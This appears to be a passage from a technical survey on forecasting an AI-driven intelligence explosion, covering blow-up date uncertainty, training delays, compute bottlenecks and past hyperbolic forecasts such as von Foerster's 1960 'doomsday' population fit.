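As the blow-up gets closer, the forecast becomes more precise in calendar time, because the remaining wait and its possible range both shrink. But Li and colleagues prove that the uncertainty never shrinks as a proportion of the time remaining, even if the forecaster knows every parameter. After each improvement, the process is back in its starting position, except that everything runs faster.

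If each improvement is a doubling, the expected time to the blow-up is always 4.2 times the current average doubling time. The 5% to 95% range is 2.1 to 7.1 times the doubling time, so its late end is 3.3 times as far away as its early end. That range is 9.7 to 31.9 months if doublings currently take 4.5 months on average, and 2.1 to 7.1 weeks if they take a week.

At the start, the forecast date is 19.0 months away. If four months pass without a doubling, the expected time remaining is still 19.0 months, because the time already waited doesn't affect how much longer the wait will be. The forecast date has therefore slipped to 23.0 months after the start. If a doubling arrives at that moment, the date immediately moves 4.5 months earlier, to 18.5 months after the start. A forecaster who applied the model perfectly would keep postponing the date between doublings and abruptly bring it forward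 at each one, which observers might mistake for incompetence.

Planning by calendar date doesn't work well under these conditions. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the blow-up. It must begin while doublings still take at least 5.6 months on average, because the chance of a blow-up within twelve months is then at most 5%. A government that needs only one month can wait until doublings take about two weeks.

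If software is already doubling every 4.5 months when AI research becomes fully automated, a government that began the twelve-month plan that day would have an 86% chance of finishing in time. To have a 95% chance, it would have to begin at least 2.3 months before full automation, without knowing exactly when that would be. These chances are for finishing before the blow-up, which is the latest possible deadline. A safeguard against a specific capability would have to be ready earlier.

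These results leave out what forecasters might learn along the way. They don't know the exponent, but watching the process could narrow down its value. That would reduce their uncertainty about the parameters, but not the uncertainty from the random waits.

### The long tail near r = 1

Uncertainty about r can spread the date much further than chance does. To show by how much, Li and colleagues fit a log-normal distribution to the interval from 0.727 to 2.094, so the logarithm of r follows a bell curve. They keep β at 1.01, use the same starting pace, and return to the smooth growth law without random waits.

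Under this distribution, r has a 74% chance of exceeding 1. If it does, the median blow-up date is 17.3 months after full automation, close to the date from the central estimates. But the wait has a 15% chance of exceeding five years and a 7% chance of exceeding ten. The mean wait is infinite, even though every value of r above 1 gives a finite date.

The infinite mean comes from values of r just above 1. A wait of more than five years requires r between 1 and about 1.11, and a wait of more than ten years requires r between 1 and about 1.05. The second range is half as wide, so it is about half as likely. In general, doubling the length of the wait halves the chance of exceeding it. Far out in the tail, each doubling of the horizon, from 10 years to 20, from 20 to 40 and so on, therefore adds about six months to the mean, so the mean grows without limit.

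A more precise estimate of r would make the tail thinner but might not remove it. The mean stays infinite for any distribution that has a positive probability density at the threshold, however small that density is. To get a finite mean, a forecaster would have to rule out values just above 1 almost entirely. Tadepalli's model gives some reason to take those values seriously, because acceleration in it depends on the smaller of the two returns ratios, which is the 1.07 for efficiency. At that ratio, each additional 1% of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only 0.07%.

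The median of 17.3 months can also mislead when quoted alone. It leaves out the 26% of cases in which no blow-up ever happens, so it makes the explosion sound more certain and closer than the assumptions imply. If these cases count as infinitely long waits, the median rises to 27.5 months. The same distribution gives a 25% chance of blow-up within one year of full automation, 47% within two years, 63% within five and 69% within ten.

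These percentages follow from an assumed distribution. Li and colleagues point out that the calculation doesn't validate that distribution or the interval behind it, and that the result is not a forecast of AI development. A different reading of the evidence could change the percentages greatly. For instance, if fixed computing power really did cut r to a third, most of the probability would move below 1.

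The infinite mean is also specific to the blow-up date. A thousandfold improvement takes a finite time whether r is above or below 1, and its mean time under the same distribution is finite too. At r = 1 it takes 45 months, so there is a 74% chance that it happens within 45 months, compared with 59% for the blow-up. A forecaster who cares about a large but finite improvement can therefore ignore the infinite tail. The range of dates is still wide, because across the 90% interval for r, the thousandfold improvement could come anywhere from 6 months to 11 years after full automation.

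## Delays, bottlenecks and limits that remove the singularity

All the dates so far assume that better AI speeds up research the moment it exists. In practice, a company has to train, test and deploy a new system before that system can help build the next one. Ord calls the length of one such cycle the generation time, a term from the study of epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. If the generation time can't shrink towards zero, the curve never reaches infinity, however much each new system improves on the last.

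### Infinitely many cycles in a finite time

Suppose AI improves in separate cycles. The nth cycle takes time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to capability. Any finite number of cycles, each with a finite gain, leaves capability finite. A curve can therefore reach infinity by some date only if infinitely many cycles fit in before it. Ord's theorem states that a blow-up date exists exactly when both of these conditions hold:

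T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite

ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite

Suppose the first cycle takes three months and each later one is 10% shorter than the one before. All the cycles together then take 30 months, so the first condition holds. If the nth cycle instead takes 3/n months, the cycles still shrink towards zero, but too slowly for their total to be finite. Ten cycles take 8.8 months, a hundred take 15.6 and a thousand take 22.5. Each further tenfold increase in the number of cycles adds about 6.9 months.

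Doing very well on one condition can't make up for failing the other. Ord describes a process that has no blow-up date because its cycle times shrink only as 1/n, even though each cycle multiplies capability by 2^A, a factor that soon becomes astronomically large. But if cycle times shrink slightly faster, as 1/n^1.01, there is a blow-up date even when the nth cycle adds just 1/n to capability.

Doubling time can't replace generation time in this test. Suppose every cycle takes three months and squares capability, starting from 2. Capability rises to 4, 16, 256 and 65,536, so successive cycles contain one, two, four and eight doublings. The average doubling time halves once per cycle, from three months to 1.5 and then 0.75. A forecaster might mistake this for the pattern in the 1985 example, where each doubling takes half as long as the last. Because every cycle here still takes three months,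 capability is finite on every date.

Even without delays, accelerating growth can stay finite. If dA/dt is proportional to A log A, the growth rate rises only in proportion to the number of doublings so far. Going from a thousand to a million takes as long as going from a million to a trillion, because both steps square the level. Ord thinks this law could arise if each AI researcher's output rose with the logarithm of the number of researchers, for instance because they learn a little from each other's work. In a smooth model this is a narrow special case, and a slight increase in the difficulty of finding ideas would rule it out. If cycles have a minimum length, however, growth is normally faster than exponential but never reaches infinity.

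### What a three-month delay does to the dates

Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to the growth law. Research labour now depends on the software that existed D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on the software that exists today:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t−D))^λ

If B stands for A^β, the equation becomes much simpler:

dB/dt = C × B(t−D)^r

where C is a constant. During the first D months, the right-hand side depends only on software from before the start, so B grows by a finite amount. The next D months depend only on that finite stretch, and so on. B is therefore finite on every date, for any r and any delay above zero, even a delay of one day.

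If r is above 1, growth is still very fast. In the long run, log A is multiplied by r during each delay period, so log A doubles every D × log 2/log r months. With r = 1.386 and a three-month delay, that is about 6.4 months. Doubling log A squares A, so in that time a system a million times better than the first would become a trillion times better than the first.

The next table uses the central exponents and a starting pace of 15.4% a month. It assumes that software did not change during the delay period just before the start.

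| Delay | Gain after 12 months | Tenfold (months) | Thousandfold (months) | Millionfold (months) | Blow-up date (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26-fold | 9.9 | 15.5 | 16.6 | 16.7 |
| 1 month | 8.7-fold | 12.5 | 22.7 | 27.9 | never |
| 3 months | 4.8-fold | 16.4 | 32.8 | 43.4 | never |
| Steady exponential growth | 6.3-fold | 15.0 | 44.9 | 89.7 | never |

The three-month delay more than doubles the wait for a thousandfold improvement. It also makes the choice of threshold matter again, because the doubling times no longer add up to a finite total. The millionfold improvement comes about a month after the thousandfold one without the delay, but almost 11 months after it with the delay.

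The delay also slows early progress. After a year, software is 26 times better without the delay but less than five times better with it, which is less improvement than under steady exponential growth. This is partly due to the assumed starting point, where the research workforce gains nothing from the new software for the first three months while new ideas are already getting harder to find. A workforce that was already growing before full automation would do somewhat better.

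The explosion is still fast by ordinary standards. On the three-month curve, software is doubling about every seven weeks when it reaches a thousandfold improvement, and about every three weeks when it reaches a millionfold improvement.

Chan and colleagues report that the largest training runs can take three months or longer, so three months is a realistic figure for this part of the loop. They consider these runs the most significant of the slow steps in AI research. But developers can also improve a model after its main training, without a new run, and more efficient training could reach a given capability sooner. Chan and colleagues have no direct evidence of how far these methods can go.

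The theorem doesn't cover such shortcuts, because Li and colleagues' proof depends on where the delay appears in the equation and does not apply if there is also an instantaneous channel of feedback. Ord's argument is broader, since any real channel takes some time, but feedback loops differ enormously in length. Replacing the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips takes decades, improving the main training process takes months, and rewriting the software tools around a model can take seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly if the slower parts stay the same. For example, an AI agent that keeps redesigning its own tools would make some gains, but would probably reach a limit unless the underlying model also improved.

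### Inputs that grow more slowly than AI labour

AI research also needs computing power, data and, for better hardware, factories and physical work. Better software can't increase the supply of these inputs as fast as it can increase the number of automated researchers. Whether shortages stop the acceleration depends on how easily researchers can do without these inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues show why one weak link in the feedback loop can stop growth from accelerating. They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when an input rises by 1%, and multiply the elasticities along the loop to get its strength. With the central exponents, a 1% improvement in software raises the pace of progress by 1.40% through the larger workforce and lowers it by 0.01% through other effects, a net increase of 1.39%. Growth accelerates if the net increase is above 1%,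 so a shortage that weakened the workforce link to less than 72% of its strength would end the acceleration.

The share of research that depends on physical inputs may be large enough to do this. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) models technological research in general and combines cognitive labour C with physical labour and capital P by multiplication:

research effort = C^0.7 × P^0.3

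The 0.7 comes from US data in which labour accounts for about 70% of research spending. If AI research had the same split and P stayed fixed, the workforce link would keep 70% of its strength, just below the required 72%. The returns ratio would fall from 1.386 to 0.97. A thousandfold improvement would take about 50 months instead of 15.5, and there would be no blow-up date. This formula is fairly favourable to an explosion because it assumes that enough cognitive labour can make up for any shortage of physical inputs.

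Suppose that research labour grows hyperbolically while computing power grows only exponentially. If research effort is the product of the two, each raised to some positive power, it reaches infinity on the same date as labour does. Computing power only changes how fast effort grows before then. If every experiment instead needs a fixed amount of both, research effort can't grow faster than computing power. Labour then can't keep growing hyperbolically either, because it depends on software that the research produces.

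In that second case, software eventually grows exponentially at r times the growth rate of computing power. If computing power doubled every 12 months, software would double about every 8.7 months, which is slower than the 4.5 months that Chan and colleagues start from. Full automation would not have triggered an explosion, because software progress would depend on how fast the supply of chips grew.

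A shortage of data could impose a similar limit, though more in some fields than in others. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, developers already get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. This method suits AI research because agents can test many changes quickly, but it suits biology less well because many tests there involve slow, expensive experiments. Progress in other fields might therefore remain much slower than in AI, even during an explosion in the efficiency of AI software.

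### The strongest case that computing power is the limit

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates how easily research labour can replace computing power, a quantity called the elasticity of substitution, σ. If computing power is fixed, plentiful labour can make up for it when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, even unlimited labour raises research effort only to a ceiling.

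That ceiling can be very low. If σ = 0.5 and the two inputs have equal weight, ten times as many researchers with the same computers raise research effort by a factor of 1.8. A hundred times as many raise it by a factor of 1.98, and no number of researchers can double it. With σ = 2, the same increases in researchers raise it by factors of 4.3 and 30.

Whitfill and Wu estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If companies responded by buying much more computing per employee, the two inputs are probably good substitutes. The estimated σ of 2.58 suggests that they are.

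But researchers may need experiments close in size to the largest models, because some ideas that work in small models fail in large ones. The second version of the analysis therefore measures experimental capacity by the number of such experiments a company could afford. These became more expensive as models grew, even though computing got cheaper. The estimated σ is then −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers achieves nothing without more large experiments.

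This is the strongest published evidence that a shortage of computing power would prevent an explosion. Better software might not relieve the shortage, because a more efficient training method reduces the computing power needed for experiments and for the final training run in the same proportion. A company that uses the computing power it saves to train larger models can therefore run no more frontier-scale experiments than before. Predicting the results of large models from much smaller ones would help, but a fixed ability to do so raises the number of experiments only once. AI would have to get steadily better at such predictions to keep the explosion going.

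The data behind this result are weak, however, with 27 observations from four companies. Whitfill and Wu had no separate figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always one third of training computing, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This practically fixes the number of frontier-scale experiments, which the second version is supposed to measure. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much. An elasticity below zero is also impossible in their model, although a true value slightly above zero would fit the data.

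Chan and colleagues consider the question open. Researchers already make useful predictions from very small experiments, and AI might improve on those predictions, but nobody knows whether the necessary experiments will keep growing with the largest models. Forecasters can therefore read the same ten years of data as allowing an explosion or as ruling one out unless the supply of computing power also grows explosively.

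### When other sectors join the feedback loop

A shortage of computing power is a permanent limit only if AI can't help produce more of it. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models research as a network in which progress in one sector makes research in others more productive. Better chips, for example, speed up software research, and better software helps design chips. The model also has an economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh the rising difficulty of finding ideas.

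This makes an explosion possible even where software research alone would slow down. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and 5% automation of the other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. Six years is much longer than the 17 or 19 months in the software-only calculations, and is compatible with several years in which the physical economy changes little.

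Tasks that resist automation are another possible bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that these don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Tadepalli works out a similar condition for AI research. If AI can perform a share α of the research tasks, unlimited AI labour can raise research output to at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what the human researchers would achieve alone, where σ describes how well output on one task can replace output on another.

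With the value Tadepalli uses, σ = 0.61, this maximum is about sixfold when AI can do half of the tasks, 370-fold at 90% and 130,000-fold at 99%. It rises steeply because human researchers can concentrate on the tasks that remain. Acceleration can continue only if the maximum rises fast enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. Efficiency must also improve fast enough to keep the supply of AI labour growing, because otherwise research output won't approach the maximum. If AI could never do the last 10% of tasks, the explosion would eventually stop, though perhaps only after a very large speed-up. Tadepalli's model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so it can't show whether a lack of chips would stop the explosion sooner.

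Ord argues that economic growth models of this kind make singularities look easier to reach than they are, because they treat feedback as continuous. A minimum generation time would remove the singularity from the simulation, but growth in the years before the predicted date might still be enormous. The forecast is therefore useful for estimating the time to some large but finite change, and "within six years" is a good estimate of that only if the delays are short compared with six years.

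### Early brakes and late ceilings

A limit on the speed of growth can remove the singularity without changing the near-term forecast. The singularity can also remain even if slower progress delays the forecast by years. To compare these effects, we can assume that growth follows the hyperbola until software reaches some maximum doubling rate, then continues exponentially at that rate.

| Fastest possible doubling | Maximum speed reached after (months) | Gain by then | Thousandfold improvement (months) | Millionfold improvement (months) |
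|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | never | – | 15.5 | 16.6 |
| 1 week | 15.8 | 2,000-fold | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| 1 month | 12.9 | 47-fold | 17.4 | 27.3 |
| 3 months | 5.5 | 2.8-fold | 30.9 | 60.8 |

All three limits remove the blow-up date. The one-week limit does not delay the thousandfold improvement and delays the millionfold one by little more than a month. The three-month limit doubles the wait for the thousandfold improvement. The argument that the late stages hardly affect the date therefore still holds under a speed limit, provided that the limit applies only after the improvement being forecast.

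In the kind of explosion Ord expects, progress begins as an exponential driven by human researchers, accelerates as AI shortens the cycles, and settles into a much faster exponential when the cycles can't get any shorter. It finally levels off as AI approaches a maximum level. In the earlier example of cycles that each take 10% less time than the last, a minimum cycle length of one week would start to matter after 27.7 of the 30 months, and a minimum of one month after 20.

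A maximum level of capability usually has even less effect on the early dates. Suppose growth slows as software approaches a ceiling of a million times its starting level, with the pace multiplied by 1 − A/1,000,000. The thousandfold improvement then comes about half an hour later than without the ceiling. With a ceiling of ten thousand times the starting level, it comes about two days later.

But nobody knows how high the ceiling is. Ord lists several limits that AI might reach long before the limits of intelligence itself, which people often treat as the ceiling when they discuss intelligence explosions. These include the best that neural networks or silicon chips can do, and gaps in the available training data. Growth could even stop because of a limitation in the AI system that started it. If the ceiling were only thirty times the starting level, the thousandfold improvement would never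 happen, and the ceiling would affect growth within the first year or so.

Companies or governments could also slow progress deliberately by moving automated researchers from improving AI to other work, such as safety. Li and colleagues calculate that moving a constant share can delay the blow-up date a lot but never removes it. Permanently moving half of the researchers would delay it from 16.7 to 44 months after full automation. To remove it, the share would have to keep rising with capability, reaching 47% after a tenfold improvement and 85% after a thousandfold one. Growth would then stay exponential at its starting pace, and the thousandfold improvement would take 45 months, only about four months longer than if half of the researchers were moved permanently. Progress would be faster at first under the rising share. After two years, software would be about 40 times better, compared with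 less than eight times better under the constant 50% share.

For near-term forecasts, the important limits are therefore those that companies already face or will reach within a few doublings, such as long training runs and the supply of computing power for experiments. The present pace of progress already reflects these limits, so subtracting them again would count them twice. The forecaster has to judge whether they would keep the pace from rising if the research workforce suddenly grew. Ord suggests requiring the leading companies to report their generation times, especially for a model's main training and the reinforcement learning that follows. A series of these reports would show whether the cycles are getting shorter, which a record of rising capability can't show by itself.

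## Singularity dates drawn from human history, and how they fared

Forecasters used records of accelerating growth to predict singularity dates long before anyone could measure AI progress. The best-known date, Friday 13 November 2026, has just passed. It comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of human population estimates. The curve reached infinity in the middle of that month.

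### From population estimates to a date

The physicist Heinz von Foerster and his co-authors began with a difference between people and other animals. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their growth rate falls as their numbers rise, and the population levels off. People can communicate and cooperate. A larger human population might therefore be better at overcoming natural hazards, and its growth rate might rise with its size. In symbols, with N for population:

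dN/dt = a₀N^(1+1/k)

This is the hyperbolic growth law with growth exponent ε = 1/k. The constants a₀ and k and the blow-up date have to be estimated from the data.

The authors collected 24 estimates of world population for dates between the time of Christ and 1958, leaving out any that seemed to have been copied from another. They then chose the constants that made the squared gaps between the curve and the estimates as small as possible. The result was

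N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.990

where t is the year. The value of k makes ε about 1.01, so each doubling takes about half as long as the one before, as in Solomonoff's example. The curve typically missed the estimates by about 7%.

The date had a stated margin of 5.5 years either way, far too wide to pick out a day. Joel Cohen, a mathematical biologist interviewed in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026* (Gibbs, 2026), calls the exact day a joke, because 13 November was von Foerster's birthday.

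Von Foerster and his co-authors also did not expect an infinite population. Their date would hold only if growth continued as it had for two millennia. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, writes in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026) that it was partly meant to show how hopeless a model with unchanging rules is. The historian Alan MacEachern, who went through von Foerster's archive for *Dr. Doom and the Housewife* (2026), finds the intention harder to determine, because von Foerster defended the article, apparently in earnest, and then never wrote about demography again. Whatever he intended, the formula makes definite predictions, which we can now test against sixty-six years of census data.

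### How the population left the curve

The next table compares the formula with rounded United Nations estimates, in billions of people. It also includes a much simpler forecast, which starts from the actual 1960 population and assumes it keeps growing at the late-1950s rate of about 1.8% a year.

| Start of year | Formula | Steady 1.8% growth | Actual | Annual growth rate on the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
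| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.5% |
| 1975 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 1.9% |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.1 | 5.3 | 2.7% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 | 6.1 | 3.7% |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 14% |

For three decades the formula was never off by much more than 10%. By 2000 it was about 13% too high, and by 2020 it was too high by a factor of 3.4.

Observers disagree by about twenty years over when the formula failed. MacEachern told Gibbs that it began to lose accuracy around 1993. Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, notes that in 1994, halfway to the date, population was above the formula's prediction. But the historical sociologist Andrey Korotayev, in *The 21st Century Singularity in the Big History Perspective* (2025), says population began to depart from the hyperbola in the early 1970s.

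The dates differ because some refer to population size and others to population growth. Annual growth peaked at just over 2% in the 1960s, then fell to about 1.7% by 1990, when the formula required 2.7%, and to about 1% by 2020. But in the 1970s there were about 10% more people than the formula predicted, so someone who checked only the total would not have seen the formula fail until its prediction overtook the real population about two decades later.

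The simpler forecast was closer than the formula on every later date in the table. The comparison slightly favors the simpler forecast, which starts from the correct figure for 1960. If the formula had started there too, it would have been slightly more accurate in 1990 but would still have reached 7.4 billion in 2000. Expecting acceleration therefore improved accuracy little or not at all over the first thirty years, and made the forecast far worse afterwards.

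Growth slowed because families had fewer children. The global birth rate is now roughly half what it was in 1960, according to *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026* (Shendruk, 2026). Cohen criticizes von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing smaller families. The 1960 paper does discuss smaller families, but as something society would have to bring about through a control mechanism, which von Foerster and his coauthors called a "peoplo-stat". They calculated that it would have to halve the birth rate, to a little over two children per family, and expected this to be extraordinarily difficult. Birth rates then fell by about that much without any worldwide mechanism.

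Demographers still can't say when population growth will end. The United Nations expects the world's population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. According to 红星新闻's *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), a study by the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a co-author puts the peak at 9 billion in 2056 and estimates that women now have an average of about 2.2 children, or fewer.

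The formula would have failed even if birth rates had stayed high. If every country had 50 births a year per thousand people, close to the highest national rates on record, and nobody ever died, the population would grow by 5% a year. The formula requires faster growth than that from about 2007 onwards. Because children need many years to grow up and have children of their own, the population can't become infinite by a finite date. Anyone could have worked out this biological limit in 1960, but the fall in birth rates was harder to foresee, and it ended the acceleration more than thirty years before the limit would have.

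### Why forecasters took such fits seriously

In *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer gave a reason to expect this particular curve, so its match with the past may not be just luck.

Kremer's argument has two parts. The first is about ideas. An invention can be used by everyone, however many people there are, so if each person is equally likely to invent something, a population twice as large will improve its technology twice as fast. With A for the level of technology and g for a constant:

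growth rate of A = gN

The second part comes from Thomas Malthus. Through most of history, better technology led to more people, not richer people. If the amount of land is fixed, output is proportional to A × N^α, where α is less than 1, and output per person falls as the land gets more crowded. The population grows until output per person is only just enough to live on. N is then proportional to A^(1/(1−α)), and its growth rate is 1/(1−α) times that of technology. Putting the two parts together gives

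growth rate of N = gN/(1−α)

The growth rate is proportional to the population, so growth is hyperbolic with ε = 1. Von Foerster and his co-authors had estimated ε at 1.01 from the data alone.

Kremer tested this in two ways. He compared growth rates with population sizes in estimates going back a million years, and larger populations tended to grow faster. His second test, which doesn't depend on fitting a curve, used the regions that rising seas separated when the last ice age ended. On Kremer's theory, regions with more land, and so more people, should have advanced further by the time Europeans reconnected them around 1500. Eurasia and Africa had advanced furthest, followed by the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and finally Flinders Island, where the inhabitants had died out, and this order matched the theory.

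This is good evidence for the first part of the theory, but the second part stopped holding. Once people are rich enough, further gains in income go with smaller families, so better technology no longer produces a proportionally larger population. Kremer included this change in a fuller version of the model, in which population growth eventually falls. The theory that best explains the hyperbola therefore also explains why it ended, and it never implied a singularity in 2026.

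The 1960 forecast failed because of this mechanism. Its curve was fitted correctly, and no better statistical technique would have predicted the coming fall in birth rates from 24 population totals.

### Later dates from longer records

Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette later fitted similar curves to population, economic output and stock prices in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population, economic and financial indices* (2001). Some of their curves include waves that get shorter as the critical date approaches. They estimated a critical date of 2052, plus or minus ten years, for both population and output.

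They already knew that population growth had peaked around 1970, and they interpreted the peak as the singularity being rounded off, a sign that the world had begun moving to a new regime. Kendiukhov quotes their view that singularities are "always mathematical idealizations" that foreshadow some important change. Reading a blow-up date this way is sensible, but it makes the forecast much harder to test, because a slowdown decades before the date now counts as evidence for it.

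In *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020), David Roodman tried to account for chance by fitting a random growth process to estimates of world economic output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. In this model, a plague or a lucky run of inventions affects all later growth, because the growth rate depends on the level of output. Most of the historical figures fell near the middle of the model's predicted range. The fitted model made an explosion, in which output becomes infinite, nearly certain, with a median date of 2047. Roodman didn't take the infinity literally, because it would break the laws of physics. When he added natural resources that growth uses up, the explosion turned into a collapse. He concluded that the historical record shows instability more than inevitable growth.

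A third group of dates comes from lists of milestones. The futurist Ray Kurzweil plotted major events in the history of life and technology against the time until the next one, partly from a list that Theodore Modis had compiled in Geneva. Alexander Panov compiled another in Moscow. Korotayev turned the gaps between events into rates, so that a gap of 100 years becomes 0.01 milestones a year, and looked for the blow-up date that gave the best fit. Modis's list gave

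milestones per year = 2.054 / (2029 − t)^1.003

Panov's list gave almost the same equation, with a blow-up date of 2027. Each curve accounts for about 99.9% of the variation in its list. An exponential curve, the pattern Kurzweil had described, accounts for only 28% of the variation in Modis's list.

| Source | Record | Blow-up date | Stated uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 0 to 1958 | 2026.87 | ± 5.5 years |
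| Johansen and Sornette | Population and economic output | 2052 | ± 10 years |
| Roodman | Economic output, 10,000 BCE to 2019 | 2047 | median of a distribution |
| Korotayev, from Modis's list | 27 milestones over 10 billion years | 2029 | none |
| Korotayev, from Panov's list | 20 milestones over 4 billion years | 2027 | none |

The first two ranges don't overlap, although both are based partly on the same history of world population. The 1960 range ends in mid-2032, and the 2001 range begins in 2042.

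The agreement between the two lists of milestones is more impressive at first sight. Korotayev found that Modis and Panov shared no sources and chose many different events. He had doubted such lists and still objects to how both men selected and dated their events, but the close fits persuaded him that the acceleration was real.

The dates have much weaker support than the fits suggest, though. All but five of Modis's 27 milestones are more than a thousand years old. Moving the blow-up date by twenty years changes the time between it and any of those older milestones by less than 2%, so they barely affect the choice of date. That choice depends on the last five, which run from the Renaissance to the internet.

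These recent milestones are also the most open to bias, because people remember more events from the last century than from any earlier one. If a list contains about as many events from the last hundred years as from the nine hundred before that, and as many again from the nine thousand before those, the result is a hyperbola whose blow-up date is close to the time of writing. Two people could produce it independently either because they share a point of view or because they have found a law of history.

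A forecast of milestones can't be proved wrong as clearly as a forecast of population, because whether a milestone has occurred is a matter of opinion. Modis's curve puts milestones about 14 years apart in 2000 and about one year apart by the end of 2026, each comparable to the discovery of the structure of DNA.

Korotayev takes the dates as marking an inflection point, where a very long acceleration gives way to slower change, so he doesn't expect an explosion at the end of the decade. He argues that the slowdown began some decades ago, as it did for population. A researcher can therefore accept the hyperbola, and a blow-up date only a few years away, and still expect progress to slow, which is the opposite of the usual conclusion.

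### Other readings of the same history

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that world output ever followed a single accelerating curve. *Long-Term Growth as a Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000) divides its history into eras of hunting, farming and industry, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson estimates that output doubled roughly every 200,000 years or more in the hunting era, every 900 years in the farming era, and every six years once industry was fully established.

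Each era multiplied output by a few hundred and grew roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. A smooth curve drawn through such steps closely resembles a hyperbola. If output rises 300-fold in an era and the growth rate then rises 100-fold, the curve has an average growth exponent of about 0.8. With only three eras to compare, it is hard to tell from the record whether growth came in steps or followed a smooth curve.

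But they imply different things about the next few years. On a hyperbola, growth speeds up steadily, so forecasters can estimate the time left from the present pace. In Hanson's account, the growth rate stays much the same until a new era begins, so the present pace doesn't indicate when that will happen. He thought the pattern weakly suggested a new era within the next century, in which output might double in a matter of days. This forecast is more dramatic than what most hyperbolas give for any particular year, but much vaguer about the date.

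Ben Garfinkel argues in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) that figures for population and output before modern times are mostly guesswork, too unreliable to show whether growth sped up steadily over thousands of years. Without them, the strongest remaining evidence of acceleration is the large increase in growth around the Industrial Revolution, which could have been a single event with its own causes.

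The 1960 formula gives a world population of about 95 million at the time of Christ, whereas historians today usually cite estimates from about 170 million to 400 million. The formula fitted its original data to within 7%, so the data for that period must have been much lower than today's estimates. Later fits to better figures don't settle the matter. Korotayev's hyperbola accounts for 99.6% of the variation in population between 1000 and 1970, but most of that variation comes from the last two centuries, so the percentage would be high even if the curve were badly wrong about the Middle Ages.

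In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus looked for signs of an approaching singularity in modern economic statistics. He tested whether computers and software can replace other inputs so easily that growth feeds on itself. If they can, productivity growth should be speeding up, and capital, especially information technology, should be taking a rising share of the economy. Most of the tests were negative. A few indicators were moving in the predicted direction, but at their recent pace they would take about a century to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

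These results count against the view that the whole economy was already close to a blow-up in 2015. They are weaker evidence about an explosion that starts inside a few AI companies, which national statistics might not show at first. Nordhaus also extended trends in a straight line, and if the indicators were accelerating, they would reach the relevant levels sooner than he projected. Kendiukhov adds that the tests don't distinguish growth that blows up at a particular date from growth that only speeds up.

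### Why the stated margin was so narrow

Von Foerster and his co-authors thought their date was fairly safe because they were extending the record by only 4%, from 1,958 years of data to about 2,027. Hyperbolic growth can make this kind of extrapolation look easy. With ε close to 1, 1/N falls in a roughly straight line to zero at the blow-up date. By 1958 it had already fallen more than 96% of the way, so small errors in the slope hardly change the date when it reaches zero.

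The margin of 5.5 years accounts for scatter around the line, but not for the possibility that the line will bend. On the fitted curve, the population doubled slightly less than five times between the time of Christ and 1958, and it would have to double infinitely many times in the remaining 69 years. Those years extend the record by only 4%, but doublings are a better measure of the extrapolation here, because the limits on growth (food, space, the length of a childhood, the wishes of parents) depend on how large the population is and how fast it grows, not on the date.

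The forecast also seemed to get better with time. The 1960 paper calculates that Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30, and it puts its own margin of error at about 10. But the time left before the date was shrinking too, and as a share of that time the error was roughly a quarter for both Charlemagne and Elizabeth, about an eighth for Napoleon and 15% in 1960. Any forecaster who relied on the curve would have become surer of the calendar date with each generation, and surest in the 1960s, just as growth was about to turn down.

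The paper notes that the curve also fails when run backwards, reaching a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, much further back than any estimate of the age of the universe allows. It explains that the assumption about communication must break down for such early times. That explanation is fair, but it applies equally to the future, because a growth law that depends on how people behave holds only while they behave that way.

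### Whether AI repairs the broken link

Defenders of the long-run hyperbola reply that the feedback loop behind it has only been interrupted. In Kremer's theory, more output led to more people, and more people led to more ideas. The first link broke when rising incomes stopped leading families to have more children. In *1960*, Alexander (2019) suggests that AI could replace that link by turning money into researchers. Higher output would pay for more computers, which would run more AI researchers, whose ideas would raise output again. The research workforce could then grow without more births, and new researchers would not need to grow up or spend twenty years in education.

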